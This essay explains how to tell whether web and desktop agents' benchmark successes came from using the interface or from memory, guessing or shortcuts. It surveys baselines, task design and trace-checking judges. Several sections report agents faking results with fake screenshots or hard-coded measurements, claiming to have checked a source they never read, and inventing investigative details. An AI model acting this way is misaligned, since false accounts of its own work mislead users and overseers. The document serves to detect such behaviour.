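A closed-book run removes the whole web, but in *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) only limited how an agent could use it. Their agent enters a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. They tested it on 100 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of 15 websites on which developers had reported success rates near 90%. Graded by hand, the agent completed 51% of the tasks, with a sampling error of about ten points either way.

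The same agent completed 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark Xue and colleagues built in response. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. They define difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, so the search shortcut mostly works on tasks that involve little navigation.

In these successes, the agent read something on the web rather than recalling the answer from memory. They may well support the claim that an agent completes the task, but they are not evidence that it can operate any of the 15 websites.

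### Blind replay

State tasks need another kind of baseline. For each task that a strong model had completed, D'Oro and colleagues at Meta recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a successful run. A script then repeated those actions after a reset. The script is about one megabyte, contains no model and never receives a screenshot.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Replay's success rate |
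|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model it copies because it copies only the successes. Suppose the model passes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on any one run, and the evaluator records *k* independent runs. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. If the environment is deterministic and always resets to the same state, one recorded success is enough, because the same actions will produce the same result again. The script therefore passes task *i* with probability

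1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.

This is also the chance that the model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. The average over all tasks is the model's pass@k, so the replay's expected success rate equals pass@k.

If the model passes a task half the time, four recordings give the script a 94% chance of passing it. More recordings don't help on tasks that the model always or never passes. If the model has some chance on every task, however small, the script's expected score approaches 100% as recordings accumulate. Real environments are not perfectly deterministic, so some recorded successes fail when the script repeats them. D'Oro and colleagues left out 105 MobileWorld tasks, mostly because they lacked access to outside services or supporting servers were unstable. Leaving out these tasks probably favoured the replay.

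The 71.1% is evidence about OSWorld much more than about Claude. Claude originally found the actions by looking at the screen, and the experiment doesn't show that any model has memorized them. But we can't tell from an OSWorld score whether an agent read the screen or already knew the clicks. XLANG Lab publishes traces of verified runs, so those clicks could end up in a later model's training data.

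DigiWorld, the paper's own set of 15 Android apps, varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen. The script passed only simple navigation tasks on it, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

### The command line alone

An evaluator can also keep the model and remove only the graphical interface. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 through OSWorld twice, with the same environment, task wording and thinking budget. In one run, the agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In the other, it received no images and acted through shell commands and code, including a programmatic interface to the browser. The prompts differed only in how they described the tools.

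The command-line agent passed 79.1% of the tasks and the screen agent 77.3%. The command-line agent took about half as many steps (14.3 per task against 29.0), though a step is not quite the same unit in the two systems. Epoch AI had judged almost half of the tasks feasible from the command line. The agent's pass rate was far higher, probably in part because it could read and operate web pages through code.

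Li and colleagues scored the runs with another instance of GPT-5.5 as a judge instead of OSWorld's own scripts, which miss some successes achieved through files and accept some image edits that changed nothing. The judge received the task's grading specification, the agent's trace and read-only access to the machine. It had to fail a run unless it found concrete evidence that the agent had achieved what the user wanted.

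The researchers then checked the judge's reasoning against the real tool outputs for both agents. They looked especially for fabricated images and for verdicts that relied on the agent's own report, and found neither. The judge still had one bias on OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks, where it could fail a screen agent that recognized that a task was impossible but showed its refusal only on the screen. This bias might account for the entire gap of six or seven tasks between the two agents, so it is safest to call them equal.

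The command-line agent had its largest lead in the image editor GIMP (57.7% against 42.3%), although Yang, Jian and colleagues had expected code to give no advantage in image editing. The difference is only four tasks (15 against 11 out of 26), which is weak evidence for any conclusion. The screen agent was ahead in the word processor, the email program and tasks that span several applications.

The result of a command-line baseline also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two interfaces on 440 desktop tasks, but they required command-line agents to use ready-made commands from *CLI-Anything* instead of editing files directly. The best of these agents passed 48.2% of the tasks, against 59.1% for the best screen agent. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. After the researchers extended the commands,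 using the graders as a guide, the command-line pass rate rose to 69.3%. The ban on direct editing makes sense for comparing interfaces, but an evaluator looking for shortcuts should lift it, because an agent under test will edit files directly unless something stops it.

Li and colleagues also wrote 114 tasks that should require both the command line and the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of them with both interfaces, 3.5% with the command line alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. The screen-only score was low partly because screenshots filled the model's context window before it could finish.

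Agents still faked results on tasks that needed both interfaces. A judge that saw only the finished work passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, compared with 33.3% for a judge that also read the traces and gave no credit for things like fake screenshots or hard-coded measurements.

### Comparing the baseline with the real runs

Suppose an agent gets 140 of 200 answer tasks right with the interface, and the same model gets 50 right closed-book. It gets 48 of the tasks right both ways.

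| | Correct closed-book | Wrong closed-book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the interface | 48 | 92 | 140 |
| Wrong with the interface | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The agent's overall success rate is 70%. It got 92 of the 150 tasks that the model failed closed-book right (61.3%), and 96% of the other 50. The 61.3% is a better guide to how the agent will do when it doesn't already know the answer, although those 150 tasks may also be harder in other ways, since obscure facts are often deeper in a website.

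The 48 runs may have bypassed the interface, but the closed-book result does not prove that they did. It shows only that the model could produce the answer without the interface. Rejecting all 48 would penalize a model that can answer from memory, even for runs in which it read the page properly.

A closed-book failure doesn't show that the other 92 runs got their answers through the interface either. A model that recalls an answer on one attempt in five will fail a single closed-book test 80% of the time, and may then recall the answer during the real run. A page title or a list of search results may also supply a name that the question did not, and the model can fill in the rest from its weights, which may be what happened in the WebMD run. Closed-book testing also can't detect an agent that found the answer on a different website or requested it from the site's API, because neither is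 possible in a closed-book run.

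## Writing tasks that can only be answered from the screen

An evaluator who finds that a closed-book model passes a quarter of the tasks can correct the score afterwards, but it is usually better to write tasks that such a model can't pass. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful definition for this. Its agents receive video from a camera the user wears, for instance in smart glasses, and then shop or save videos on a website. The researchers ask whether an agent could do each task without the video.

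Take the video away, and let *H* be the set of situations that are still plausible given everything else the agent receives. For each situation *h*, let *G*ₕ be the set of outcomes that a grader should accept. The task has a shortcut if the remaining inputs identify an outcome in

⋂ *G*ₕ, taken over every *h* in *H*,

which means an outcome that is right in all of those situations. Suppose the user asks for more of the tortillas on the table, and the shop sells only one kind. The agent can order them without watching anything. A lucky guess is not a shortcut under this definition, because the same guess would be wrong in some of the plausible situations.

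The same test applies to screens. A task needs the screen if the agent's other information fits at least two situations that call for different answers. A question about the year a famous museum opened fails the test because a well-trained model can narrow the answer to one plausible year from its training alone. Benchmark designers have used several methods to make answers uncertain without the screen, and some take much more effort than others.

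### Questions that defeat recall and simple searches

*BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 questions about the live web that an agent should not be able to answer from memory or with a simple search. An agent can answer 56 of them by reading text, while the other 55 require video, audio, images or live interaction such as playing a game. The answer must not appear in Google's snippets or top results when someone searches for the question or part of it. Each question comes with a known route to the answer, about six steps long on average, and at least two authors checked it.

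Questions like these are slow to write. The authors wrote 65 themselves and paid freelancers $4 for each additional question accepted. They accepted only 58.2% of the freelancers' questions, and found that the quality of each freelancer's work declined after a few good questions.

Even some carefully written questions could be answered from text alone. The authors looked for these using text-based agents, chiefly OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches and reads but can't operate a screen. They removed 13 multimodal questions, mostly because Deep Research had found the answer in text. For one question about a video trailer, Deep Research found a forum comment about a "Dude" and correctly inferred that this was the player in the trailer, without needing the video.

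Closed-book models answered few of the remaining questions. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and DeepSeek R1 got 8.1%, and the authors judged that R1 was mainly guessing. But Deep Research got six of the 55 multimodal questions right, one more than each of two early agents that could operate a screen. The authors read its traces and found that it had guessed, with no source for five of the six answers. Ranking by score alone would have put it above agents that had used the interface.

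The filter could remove questions with a text workaround, but it could not prevent lucky guesses. One question asks for the basic colour of a circle that appears when the user presses a key on a particular website. There are only about ten basic colours, so a guess will sometimes be right. A question with thousands of possible answers would have been harder to guess.

Agents also went outside the source that a question named. Ten of Deep Research's 40 correct answers came from an unreliable source or one the question had not mentioned. OpenAI's Operator opened a copy of the encyclopedia named in a question about an ancient alphabet, left it immediately and took a wrong answer from another website. The later ChatGPT Agent did much better, with only one of its 73 correct answers found to lack a source.

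A filter of this kind catches only the workarounds that the agents available at the time could find, and a new web page can create another at any time. Song and colleagues withhold the answers and intend to replace questions that stop working, but the BearCubs website lists its last update as July 2025. Anyone who uses the questions now should run the filter again with a current agent.

### Facts newer than the model

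A model can't recall an event that happened after its training data ends. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses questions that annotators wrote about the previous 90 days. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the question writing so that they could repeat it. The answers to their 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, depend on facts from after 1 January 2026.

Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, write each question in a loop:

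- The synthesis agent starts from a person, organisation or event in recent news. It searches the web, collects facts and combines them into a question. Some of the facts may be older, but the answer must rest on a new one. The agent also replaces names and dates with vaguer descriptions, so that one search won't reveal the answer.
- The filtering agent checks the new facts against other sources and discards older facts that are too well known.
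- The guidance agent turns the question into a graph of entities and relations. It looks for clues that contribute nothing and for paths that bypass part of the reasoning, then tells the synthesis agent what to change.

After at least five rounds of this, six models attempted each question three times. The researchers discarded a question if all six models solved it. They also discarded it if more than 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, since this suggests the question has a second valid answer.

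The process needs no human writers, but it took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 per question. When people checked 400 of the questions, 87.8% had accurate evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. An agent could lose points on some of the other 12.2% even if it read every page correctly.

With search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions and 38.3% of the Chinese ones. Without tools it answered 9.0% and 14.0%, compared with 6.0% and 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The rise could be an early sign that the benchmark is decaying as newer training data begins to include the facts, or it could be the result of guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in 2025, before any of the new facts existed, and still scored 6.3% and 10.3% without tools. It may have an advantage because it wrote the questions, but its score shows that a model can get several points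 without having seen any of the new facts.

The questions will certainly become less fresh, so Wang and colleagues plan a yearly update. They will give the old questions to the strongest models without tools, remove those that a majority answer correctly, and write replacements based on later facts. More frequent updates would cost too much, and there are not enough new facts to support them. The majority rule seems too lenient, because it keeps a question that only one model can answer without tools, even when that model is the one being tested. It would be safer to drop a question as soon as any tested model can answer it without tools.

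Asking about new facts forces an agent to look something up, but not to use a screen. The agents in *EvoBrowseComp* receive text from a search tool and a page-reading tool, and never click anything.

### Changing the data, the appearance and the starting screen

A developer who controls the software can create new facts whenever a run begins. D'Oro and colleagues take this approach in DigiWorld, whose apps imitate services such as banking, shopping and email. They designed it around five principles, which they call PRISM:

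- **P**rivileged verification: the grader reads the app's internal data.
- **R**ealistic environments: the apps look and behave like real ones.
- **I**ntegrity-checked configurations: software confirms that each version of a task makes sense.
- **S**andboxed execution: the test depends on no outside service and resets completely.
- **M**ultifactorial variability: several features of the environment change independently.

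Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Combining these with details such as the amount of a payment gives more than 3.2 million configurations.

Changes to the data, starting screen and theme block different shortcuts. A question about the most recent transaction has a different answer in each set of data, so an answer recalled from another run is wrong. A new starting screen disrupts a recorded series of clicks because the first click lands in the wrong place. A new theme alters colours, fonts and spacing, which may move a button but doesn't change any answers, so an agent could still pass answer tasks from memory if a benchmark varied only the theme.

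Automatic variation can also produce broken tasks, so D'Oro and colleagues run three checks before any agent starts. The first confirms that new records refer to people, rooms or accounts that exist in the chosen data. The second rules out impossible requests, such as a transfer larger than the balance. The third runs the grader on the untouched starting state and discards the configuration if that state passes, because an agent that did nothing would get the point.

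Building the apps takes the most work, and the researchers did it by hand. Running the benchmark also takes more attempts, with 20 for each of the 387 scenarios, or 7,740 per model. That takes a few hours on many machines at once. Changing a single feature moved Claude's success rate up or down by 14 to 19 points on average. Some of that is probably chance, but a score from a single fixed configuration could clearly be misleading.

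Ten sets of data are few enough that, if they leaked into training data, a model could memorise all ten answers to a question and guess correctly about one time in ten without looking at the screen. A developer can avoid this by drawing a new value for every run.

DigiWorld also limits agents to screenshots, taps, typing and scrolling, so that they can't read the answer straight from the app's database.

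### Rules that an agent can learn only by acting

Changing the data forces an agent to look at the screen. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the agent must also act, see what happens and use the result. Its benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has six short tasks in three pairs. The two tasks in each pair have the same goal but differ in how the controls work.

In Ten-Choice, the screen shows ten identical objects, each with a hidden message that appears when the agent points at it. The agent must click the object with a given message. In the harder version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen and the agent's movements shift the whole view. The size of the shift varies between episodes, so the agent has to compare its movement with the result to work out how far to move.

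In Drag, the agent moves a shape to its matching outline. The ordinary version has no hidden rule, but in the harder version the shape moves by an unknown multiple of the agent's own movement. The third pair involves rotating part of an image, and both of its tasks have a hidden rule of this kind. The table gives each task's success rate, in per cent, over 150 episodes.

| Model | Drag | Drag with hidden rule | Ten-Choice | Ten-Choice with hidden rule |
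|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-CUA | 99.3 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32.7 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

In the ordinary Ten-Choice task, a random click is right one time in ten. Five of the agents built specially for graphical interfaces scored between 8.0% and 14.7% on it, about what random clicking would score. Few benchmarks let an evaluator work out the score expected from guessing so directly from the task.

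The harder versions are less realistic, because ordinary programs don't make people rediscover how the pointer works each time. A low score on them is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can read a spreadsheet, and it may also reflect a missing hint. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to explore first, and that the view moved with it, the agent succeeded on 41 of 50 harder Ten-Choice episodes, up from 28, and on 11 of 50 harder Drag episodes, up from one.

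The researchers have published the 900 test episodes, and the hidden values in each episode are also fixed. A script that repeated a recorded solution would probably pass, as one did on OSWorld, unless the test drew new values after every reset.

The idea may be more useful in ordinary software than in these puzzles. For example, a test shopping site could show its delivery charge only after the agent enters a postcode, and randomly choose a new charge for each run.

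### Testing drafts with an input removed

Designers often overlook shortcuts in their own tasks, so they need to test the drafts. Chen, Yi and colleagues did this throughout their development of *EgoUseBench*, which has 693 tasks on local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. They first searched the site using only the words of the user's request. If every result shared a feature that the agent was supposed to learn from a video, they broadened the search so that the catalogue no longer revealed that feature.

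They then had a coding agent solve each task without first seeing the proposed answers, and check for shortcuts and missing answers. They also ran Qwen3.5-Flash on text-only versions of the tasks and used the results to revise tasks. When an acceptable answer created a shortcut, they kept the answer and changed the request or chose another video. This was the right fix, because deleting the answer would have made the grader fail agents that chose correctly.

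Two people later reviewed 40 of the tasks, and both accepted 36. They judged whether the video supported the request and whether the list of answers was complete. They did not try to solve the tasks without the video, so the 90% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many tasks are free of shortcuts.

A screening model finds only the shortcuts it can take. A stronger model may recall a product or exploit a clue that Qwen3.5-Flash missed. Screening with one of the models under test is also a problem because it removes the questions that model can shortcut but leaves those its competitors can. Chen, Yi and colleagues avoided this by keeping Qwen3.5-Flash out of their reported results. Screening with several strong models, each given more than one attempt, would be better, though it costs more.

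In 15 of the 30 tasks where only the video changes, the new scene does not alter the correct choice. An agent that ignored the scene would pass these tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that you can't tell from the score whether it looked. The tasks are still worth including because they catch agents that change their answer whenever something new appears.

### Rules for the run

An evaluator can also keep the task unchanged and restrict how the agent does it. The simplest rule is a fixed start page, which guarantees that the agent receives one relevant screen, but the agent can still answer immediately or go to another site. *EgoUseBench* instructs agents to stay on its local websites. Blocking all other addresses as well is more reliable, and it prevents the method of one search and one click that worked on half of the WebVoyager tasks.

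Another rule requires the agent to use a tool before it answers. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Crawled to Published*, using GPT-5 mini with live web search as a baseline for their own search system. When the model could choose whether to search, it gave a substantive answer to 82% of the questions. It cited no page for 17% of those answers, and the researchers count these as answers from memory. That share was 32% on KILT-HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia, and 3% on LOONG, which asks about the accounts of small companies.

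The researchers then made the model search on every question and told it to use only what it found. It cited a page 96% to 100% of the time, but its accuracy changed by no more than four points on any benchmark. On KILT-HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.7%. The model may have found pages that confirmed what it already knew, or it may have kept answering from memory and added a citation. The figures fit both explanations, so a record of the tool call does not establish where the answer came from.

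Telling an agent to answer only from what it has observed has some effect. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o Google's snippets for the BearCubs questions and told it not to use its own knowledge, it reported finding no answer to 107 of the 111. Chen, Bilal and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a similar instruction with no text to read, and it answered no questions correctly on any benchmark. When asked to answer from its own knowledge instead, it got 67% of the KILT-HotpotQA questions right.

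The same instruction worked less well when the model was also given retrieved passages. On 100 KILT-HotpotQA questions whose passages did not contain the answer, the model still answered eight correctly. One of those answers was Michael Redgrave, the narrator of a television series. The researchers conclude that the model supplied these answers from memory. The WebMD agent was in much the same position, since it had loosely related material to read and could already make a good guess at the answer.

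A correct answer looks the same whether or not the agent followed the instruction, so the evaluator can't assume that it did. An agent that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another, as the eight answers show. The instruction is still worth including because it specifies for the agent what counts as a valid answer and makes it fairer to reject a run that breaks the rule.

The most demanding rule requires the agent to cite the screen that supports its answer, for example by giving the step number and the words it read there. The evaluator can then check the citation, but the agent may cite the wrong screen. On BrowseComp-Plus, the search-only agent in *From Crawled to Published* named the wrong person, place or work 30 times, and cited at least one source each time. Operator told its user that the answer from the other website matched the encyclopedia, which it had opened but not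 read. A person or program therefore has to compare the cited screen with the answer, and evidence checks are one way to do that.

### Revising a question about a museum

The table takes one question through five drafts. The first four each leave a way to answer without using the museum's website.

| Draft | Question | How an agent could avoid the website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what year did the Louvre open to the public? | Recall the answer, 1793 |
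| 2 | According to its website, in what year did the Louvre open to the public? | Recall the same answer, since naming a source doesn't change it |
| 3 | In what year did the Louvre last renovate a particular small gallery? | Find an article through a search engine, or recall one |
| 4 | What does the Louvre charge for an adult ticket today? | Recall an old price that happens to be current, or find the price on another site |
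| 5 | On the test museum's website, how many places are left on Saturday's tour of its oldest gallery? | Guess, or read the number from the site's server |

Draft 4 also requires someone to update the grader's correct answer whenever the museum changes its prices. Draft 5 moves the question to a local website for an invented museum. At each reset, a program randomly picks an opening year for each of five galleries and a number of remaining places, from 1 to 200, for each tour. The agent has to compare the galleries' pages to find the oldest gallery, then open the page for that gallery's Saturday tour. The grader takes the correct answer from the same data that fills the pages.

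The program should reject any draw in which two galleries share the earliest year, because the question would then have two answers. It should also reject a draw if the start page shows the number of places, since the agent could then skip the rest of the site, or if the gallery has no tour on Saturday.

Inventing a museum is less simple than giving the Louvre a false opening year on the test site, but it leaves the model with no remembered answer that could conflict with the page. If the page gave 1821 for the Louvre and the agent answered 1793, the evaluator would know that the agent had used its memory. The agent might still have read the page, concluded that it contained an error and reported the true year, which many users would prefer.

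A blind guess at the number of places is right one time in 200. The evaluator can also run the task twice with different numbers, so that an agent that gives the same answer regardless of the page can't be right both times. Checking whether the answer changes with the page also helps detect an agent that forms an answer first and browses only to confirm it.

An agent with a terminal may still request the number directly from the site's server, so a test of interface skill has to restrict the agent to screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The invented site is also likely to have fewer pop-ups and outdated pages than a real museum's site, so agents may find it easier to use than the websites they will meet in practice.

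## Checking by machine whether the answer came from the screen

Even when tasks are carefully written, some runs reach the right answer from memory or by a lucky guess, so the evaluator still has to examine the runs. A test of 200 tasks with four attempts each produces 800 traces. A program or a judge model (a language model that reads a trace and labels it) can check them all and flag the runs that need a closer look.

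### Rules that read the log

The checks that take the least compute need no judge model. A log can record the address and text of every page, what the agent typed and any reasoning the model wrote down. The table gives three rules that use this log, with examples from the invented museum's website, where the agent has to report how many places are left on Saturday's tour. The correct answer is 12.

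| Rule | Flags a run if | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page rule | The agent opened no page that holds the answer | The agent read the number in the site's own search results | The agent opened the tour page but never scrolled down to the number |
| String rule | The answer appears in no observation | The page said "twelve", or gave 20 places with 8 taken | "12" was on the screen as part of a date |
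| Order rule | The agent stated the answer before the evidence appeared | The agent guessed 12, then read the page and would have corrected a wrong guess | The agent made the same guess but did not write it down |

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the page rule to eight models. In its benchmark, MIRAGE (called PATHWAYS in an earlier version), an agent rules on a disputed Wikipedia edit, a refund request or a Reddit post. The first page often points to the wrong decision, and the deciding evidence is elsewhere. Each task lists the pages an agent should consult, and the investigation score is the share of those pages that the agent opened.

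On the Wikipedia tasks, six of the eight models scored exactly 29.5%. Very little of that score reflects investigation, because the program loads a start page before the agent acts. That page can be on the list of pages that earn credit, so an agent that never clicks can still get credit. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The simplest fix is not to count pages the agent didn't choose to open.

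An agent can also open the right page without using it. Hints about where to look raised visits to the listed pages by 3.2 points on the Wikipedia tasks, but the agents' decisions were no more accurate on average. On the refund tasks, page visits rose by 16.0 points and decision accuracy by 11.4.

Sakib and colleagues used a check similar to the string rule to find investigative steps that agents claimed but never carried out. A program extracted numbers, names and web addresses from the agent's stated reasons, then compared them with the pages visited and the known facts of the case. It found invented details, such as a figure that was on none of the visited pages, in 12.6% of 2,424 traces. In the runs without hints, the rate ranged from 6.0% to 32.2% depending on the model and the type of task. The method is better at finding false details than true ones recalled from the model's memory,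 because the true ones may match the known facts and pass.

Decision scores were higher than reasoning scores in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task type. On the Reddit tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions and 28.0% for its reasoning. Some of this gap is expected because an agent chooses its decision from a short list and gets most of the credit for a near equivalent, while its reasoning has to match specific facts. Still, the gap confirms that a correct decision is weak evidence that the agent investigated properly.

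String matching is also sensitive to formatting. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited several automatic checks. One of them read the sum 200-142-16 as the numbers 200, -142 and -16, so it missed that the agent had reused 142. Text typed by the agent can also cause a false match. If the agent searches for "museum tour 12 places", the answer appears on the screen in the search box, so the program should ignore text the agent typed.

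The order rule requires the model to write down its reasoning and the developer to make it available. All three rules give false alarms, so they are better suited to selecting runs for review than to failing them automatically.

### Evidence checks

Many answers rest on several facts, and a page can support an answer without using the same words. In EVIDENT, Nam and colleagues therefore wrote down in advance what an agent has to observe. The benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. In 77 tasks, the agent has to match the user's everyday words to the site's labels. In 71, it has to infer a requirement the user didn't state, and in the other 72 it needs a visual cue such as a badge or photograph.

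Each task comes with evidence checks, which are written statements that each describe one piece of information the agent must have observed for its answer to be justified. In one task, a user with a tiny apartment and a cousin who sometimes stays the night asks for something suitable from IKEA. The checks require that the agent identified a compact type of guest bed, that the product page showed it works as a bed without dominating the room, and that the recommendation took account of visible details such as price and dimensions.

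The annotators required the information to be visible on the website, to be necessary to justify an answer, and not to force a particular answer or route. Their guidelines rule out "The search bar was used to search for 'sofa bed'" because an agent could find the same product through a menu. To decide whether a fact was necessary, annotators asked whether the answer would be a lucky guess if the agent had not verified that fact.

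To test whether other people would write the same checks, Nam and colleagues had two annotators write new ones for 50 random tasks without seeing the originals. A third annotator compared the two sets and judged them equivalent for 48 of the 50 tasks. The third annotator also judged that the original checks followed the three principles in 49 of the 50. These are good results, but both depend on one person's judgement of free-form text.

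A few of the published checks seem to break the rule about visibility. In one task, the user wants trainers with eBay's authenticity badge, and a check requires that the agent did not infer the badge from the product's name, brand or price alone. Even if a screenshot shows the badge, it can't show what the agent inferred. Evaluators should limit new checks to what is visible on the screen.

### From screenshots to three success rates

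The judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, uses only the screenshots saved during the run, because the website may have changed since. It works in three steps:

1. It transcribes the text in each screenshot and describes visual cues, such as badges, product photos and selected buttons. It does not yet assess the answer.
2. It splits the agent's answer into separate claims, then matches each claim and each evidence check to extracted items that might support it.
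3. It decides whether those items explicitly support the claim or satisfy the check.

In the last step, the judge must mark a claim as unsupported if the judge needs a word such as "likely" or "suggests" to get from the evidence to the claim. A visible title shows that a product exists, but not that it is easy to use or suitable for a guest. The agent's own reasoning never counts as evidence.

For each task *t*, the judge decides outcome success, *s*(*t*), and two further values that are also 0 or 1. The value of *e*(*t*) is 1 if the trace satisfies all the evidence checks, and *g*(*t*) is 1 if the evidence supports all the answer's core claims. For a set of tasks *T*, the three success rates are

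task success = (1/|*T*|) Σ *s*(*t*),

evidence success = (1/|*T*|) Σ *s*(*t*) · *e*(*t*),

grounded success = (1/|*T*|) Σ *s*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) · *g*(*t*).

Each rate adds a condition to the previous one, so it can't be higher. The agent with the highest task success ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Its 83.2% breaks down as follows, with run counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Share of the 220 tasks | Runs |
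|---|---|---|
| True success: the agent saw the required evidence and its claims stayed within it | 48.6% | 107 |
| The agent saw the required evidence, but its claims went beyond it | 21.8% | 48 |
| The agent never saw all the required evidence | 12.7% | 28 |
| The answer did not complete the task | 16.8% | 37 |

Nam and colleagues call both middle groups hidden failures, but they are different problems. An agent that reads a product page and then embellishes its description has used the interface, so the 12.7% is a better starting point for counting shortcut solutions than the whole 34.5-point gap between task success and grounded success. Even the 12.7% is inexact, because an agent might read most of its answer from the page and miss one check, or see all the evidence and still answer from memory.

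Agents also differ in how they fail. On the tasks with unstated requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a successful-looking answer without the required evidence in 37% of runs. Gemini's more common fault on those tasks was to see the evidence but claim more than it supported (31%).

The size of the problem also depends on the tasks. Nam and colleagues also wrote evidence checks for 45 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark by Xue and colleagues. On these tasks, task success was 43.1% and evidence success was 41.3%. This gap of about two points doesn't support their description of agents as frequently skipping evidence on these tasks.

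### A recommendation from the Coursera home page

In one run on Coursera, an online course website, the user wanted a beginner-friendly certificate in data analytics and had five years of experience in finance but no technical background. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended Google's data analytics certificate without searching the site or opening a course page. It described the curriculum, explained why the course suits people from finance and listed jobs it could lead to.

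The home page happened to show a card for this certificate among the most popular courses. The string rule would have passed the run, because the certificate's name was on the screen before the agent gave it. The card also satisfied two of the four evidence checks, since it named the course and its provider and showed that the programme awards a credential. But the run achieved task success without evidence success, because no screenshot described the curriculum or indicated that the course suited beginners, which was what this user most needed to know.

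Nam and colleagues used a smaller judge, GPT-5.4 mini, for this example. It wrongly accepted the course title as proof of what the course covers, and the researchers corrected this by hand. The correction didn't change the outcome, because the check on suitability for beginners also failed.

### Testing the judge against people

Human annotators labelled 126 traces with the four outcomes in the table. The main judge chose the same label for 115 of them (91.27%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.864, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judge models agreed with the annotators 88.1% and 92.1% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the visual tasks, at 85.7% for the main judge. Judges and annotators rarely disagreed about whether the answer completed the task, and more often about what the agent had seen and whether it supported the answer.

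Much of this accuracy comes from extracting the evidence before judging it. Nam and colleagues gave the same judge the same traces in four forms and measured its agreement with people. The table gives the percentage agreement by run length.

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89 | 97 | 89 |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72 | 64 | 68 |
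| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text from earlier ones | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63 | 58 | 58 |

Fitting a whole run into one request to the judge requires shrinking the screenshots, which makes small print unreadable. If the judge gets a few full-size screenshots at a time, it loses track of earlier steps. Text takes up much less room, so the judge can process the whole run at once without losing the details.

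However, the later steps cannot use anything left out during extraction. In a furniture task, the agent correctly described a table's round top and slim legs from a product photo. The extracted text did not mention them, and all three judge models failed to recognise the run as a true success. The main judge also made errors of interpretation. It accepted a claim that photos of a recreation area showed a child playing in the sand, but the human annotators did not. It also raised the same kind of false alarm as the page rule, which costs less to run, when it rejected a correct answer about storm warnings in Oklahoma City because the agent had used the site's search results instead of the city's alerts page.

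Nam and colleagues separately checked the judge's most important label, which marks a run as successful but lacking required evidence. Three people reviewed all 27 completed Gemini runs with this label, and all three confirmed it for 25 of them (92.6%). With so few runs, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 77% to 98%. The review can't measure how many similar runs the judge missed, because it included only flagged runs.

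### Run length and instructions

Looking for short runs would take less work, but it may help with only some agents, because grounded runs were not consistently longer than successful runs as a whole. On the Korean tasks, Claude's grounded runs averaged 17.4 steps, compared with 12.8 for all its successful runs. Grounded runs were shorter than successful runs overall for Gemini (15.9 steps compared with 18.9) and GPT-5.4 (23.7 compared with 27.5).

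Nam and colleagues also instructed Gemini not to use its internal knowledge. Grounded successes fell from 107 to 96 of the 220 tasks, and the researchers conclude that instructions alone don't improve grounding. But successful answers without the required evidence also fell, from 28 to 15, and the grounded share of all successes rose from 58% to 69%. Although the agent completed fewer tasks, its score better reflected what it had found on the websites.

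### The objection about common sense

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their strict criterion may give too little credit to answers that combine observed evidence with common-sense inference. For example, an agent might read the width of a folding bed on a product page and conclude that the bed would suit a small room. Most people would accept this, but the judge may reject it because the page never mentions small rooms.

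They reply that grounding and correctness are separate measurements. A correct answer without verification still counts towards task success and loses only the other two labels. They add that their tasks involve details that change, such as prices. They describe the scores as a diagnosis of how agents use evidence, not a full measure of usefulness.

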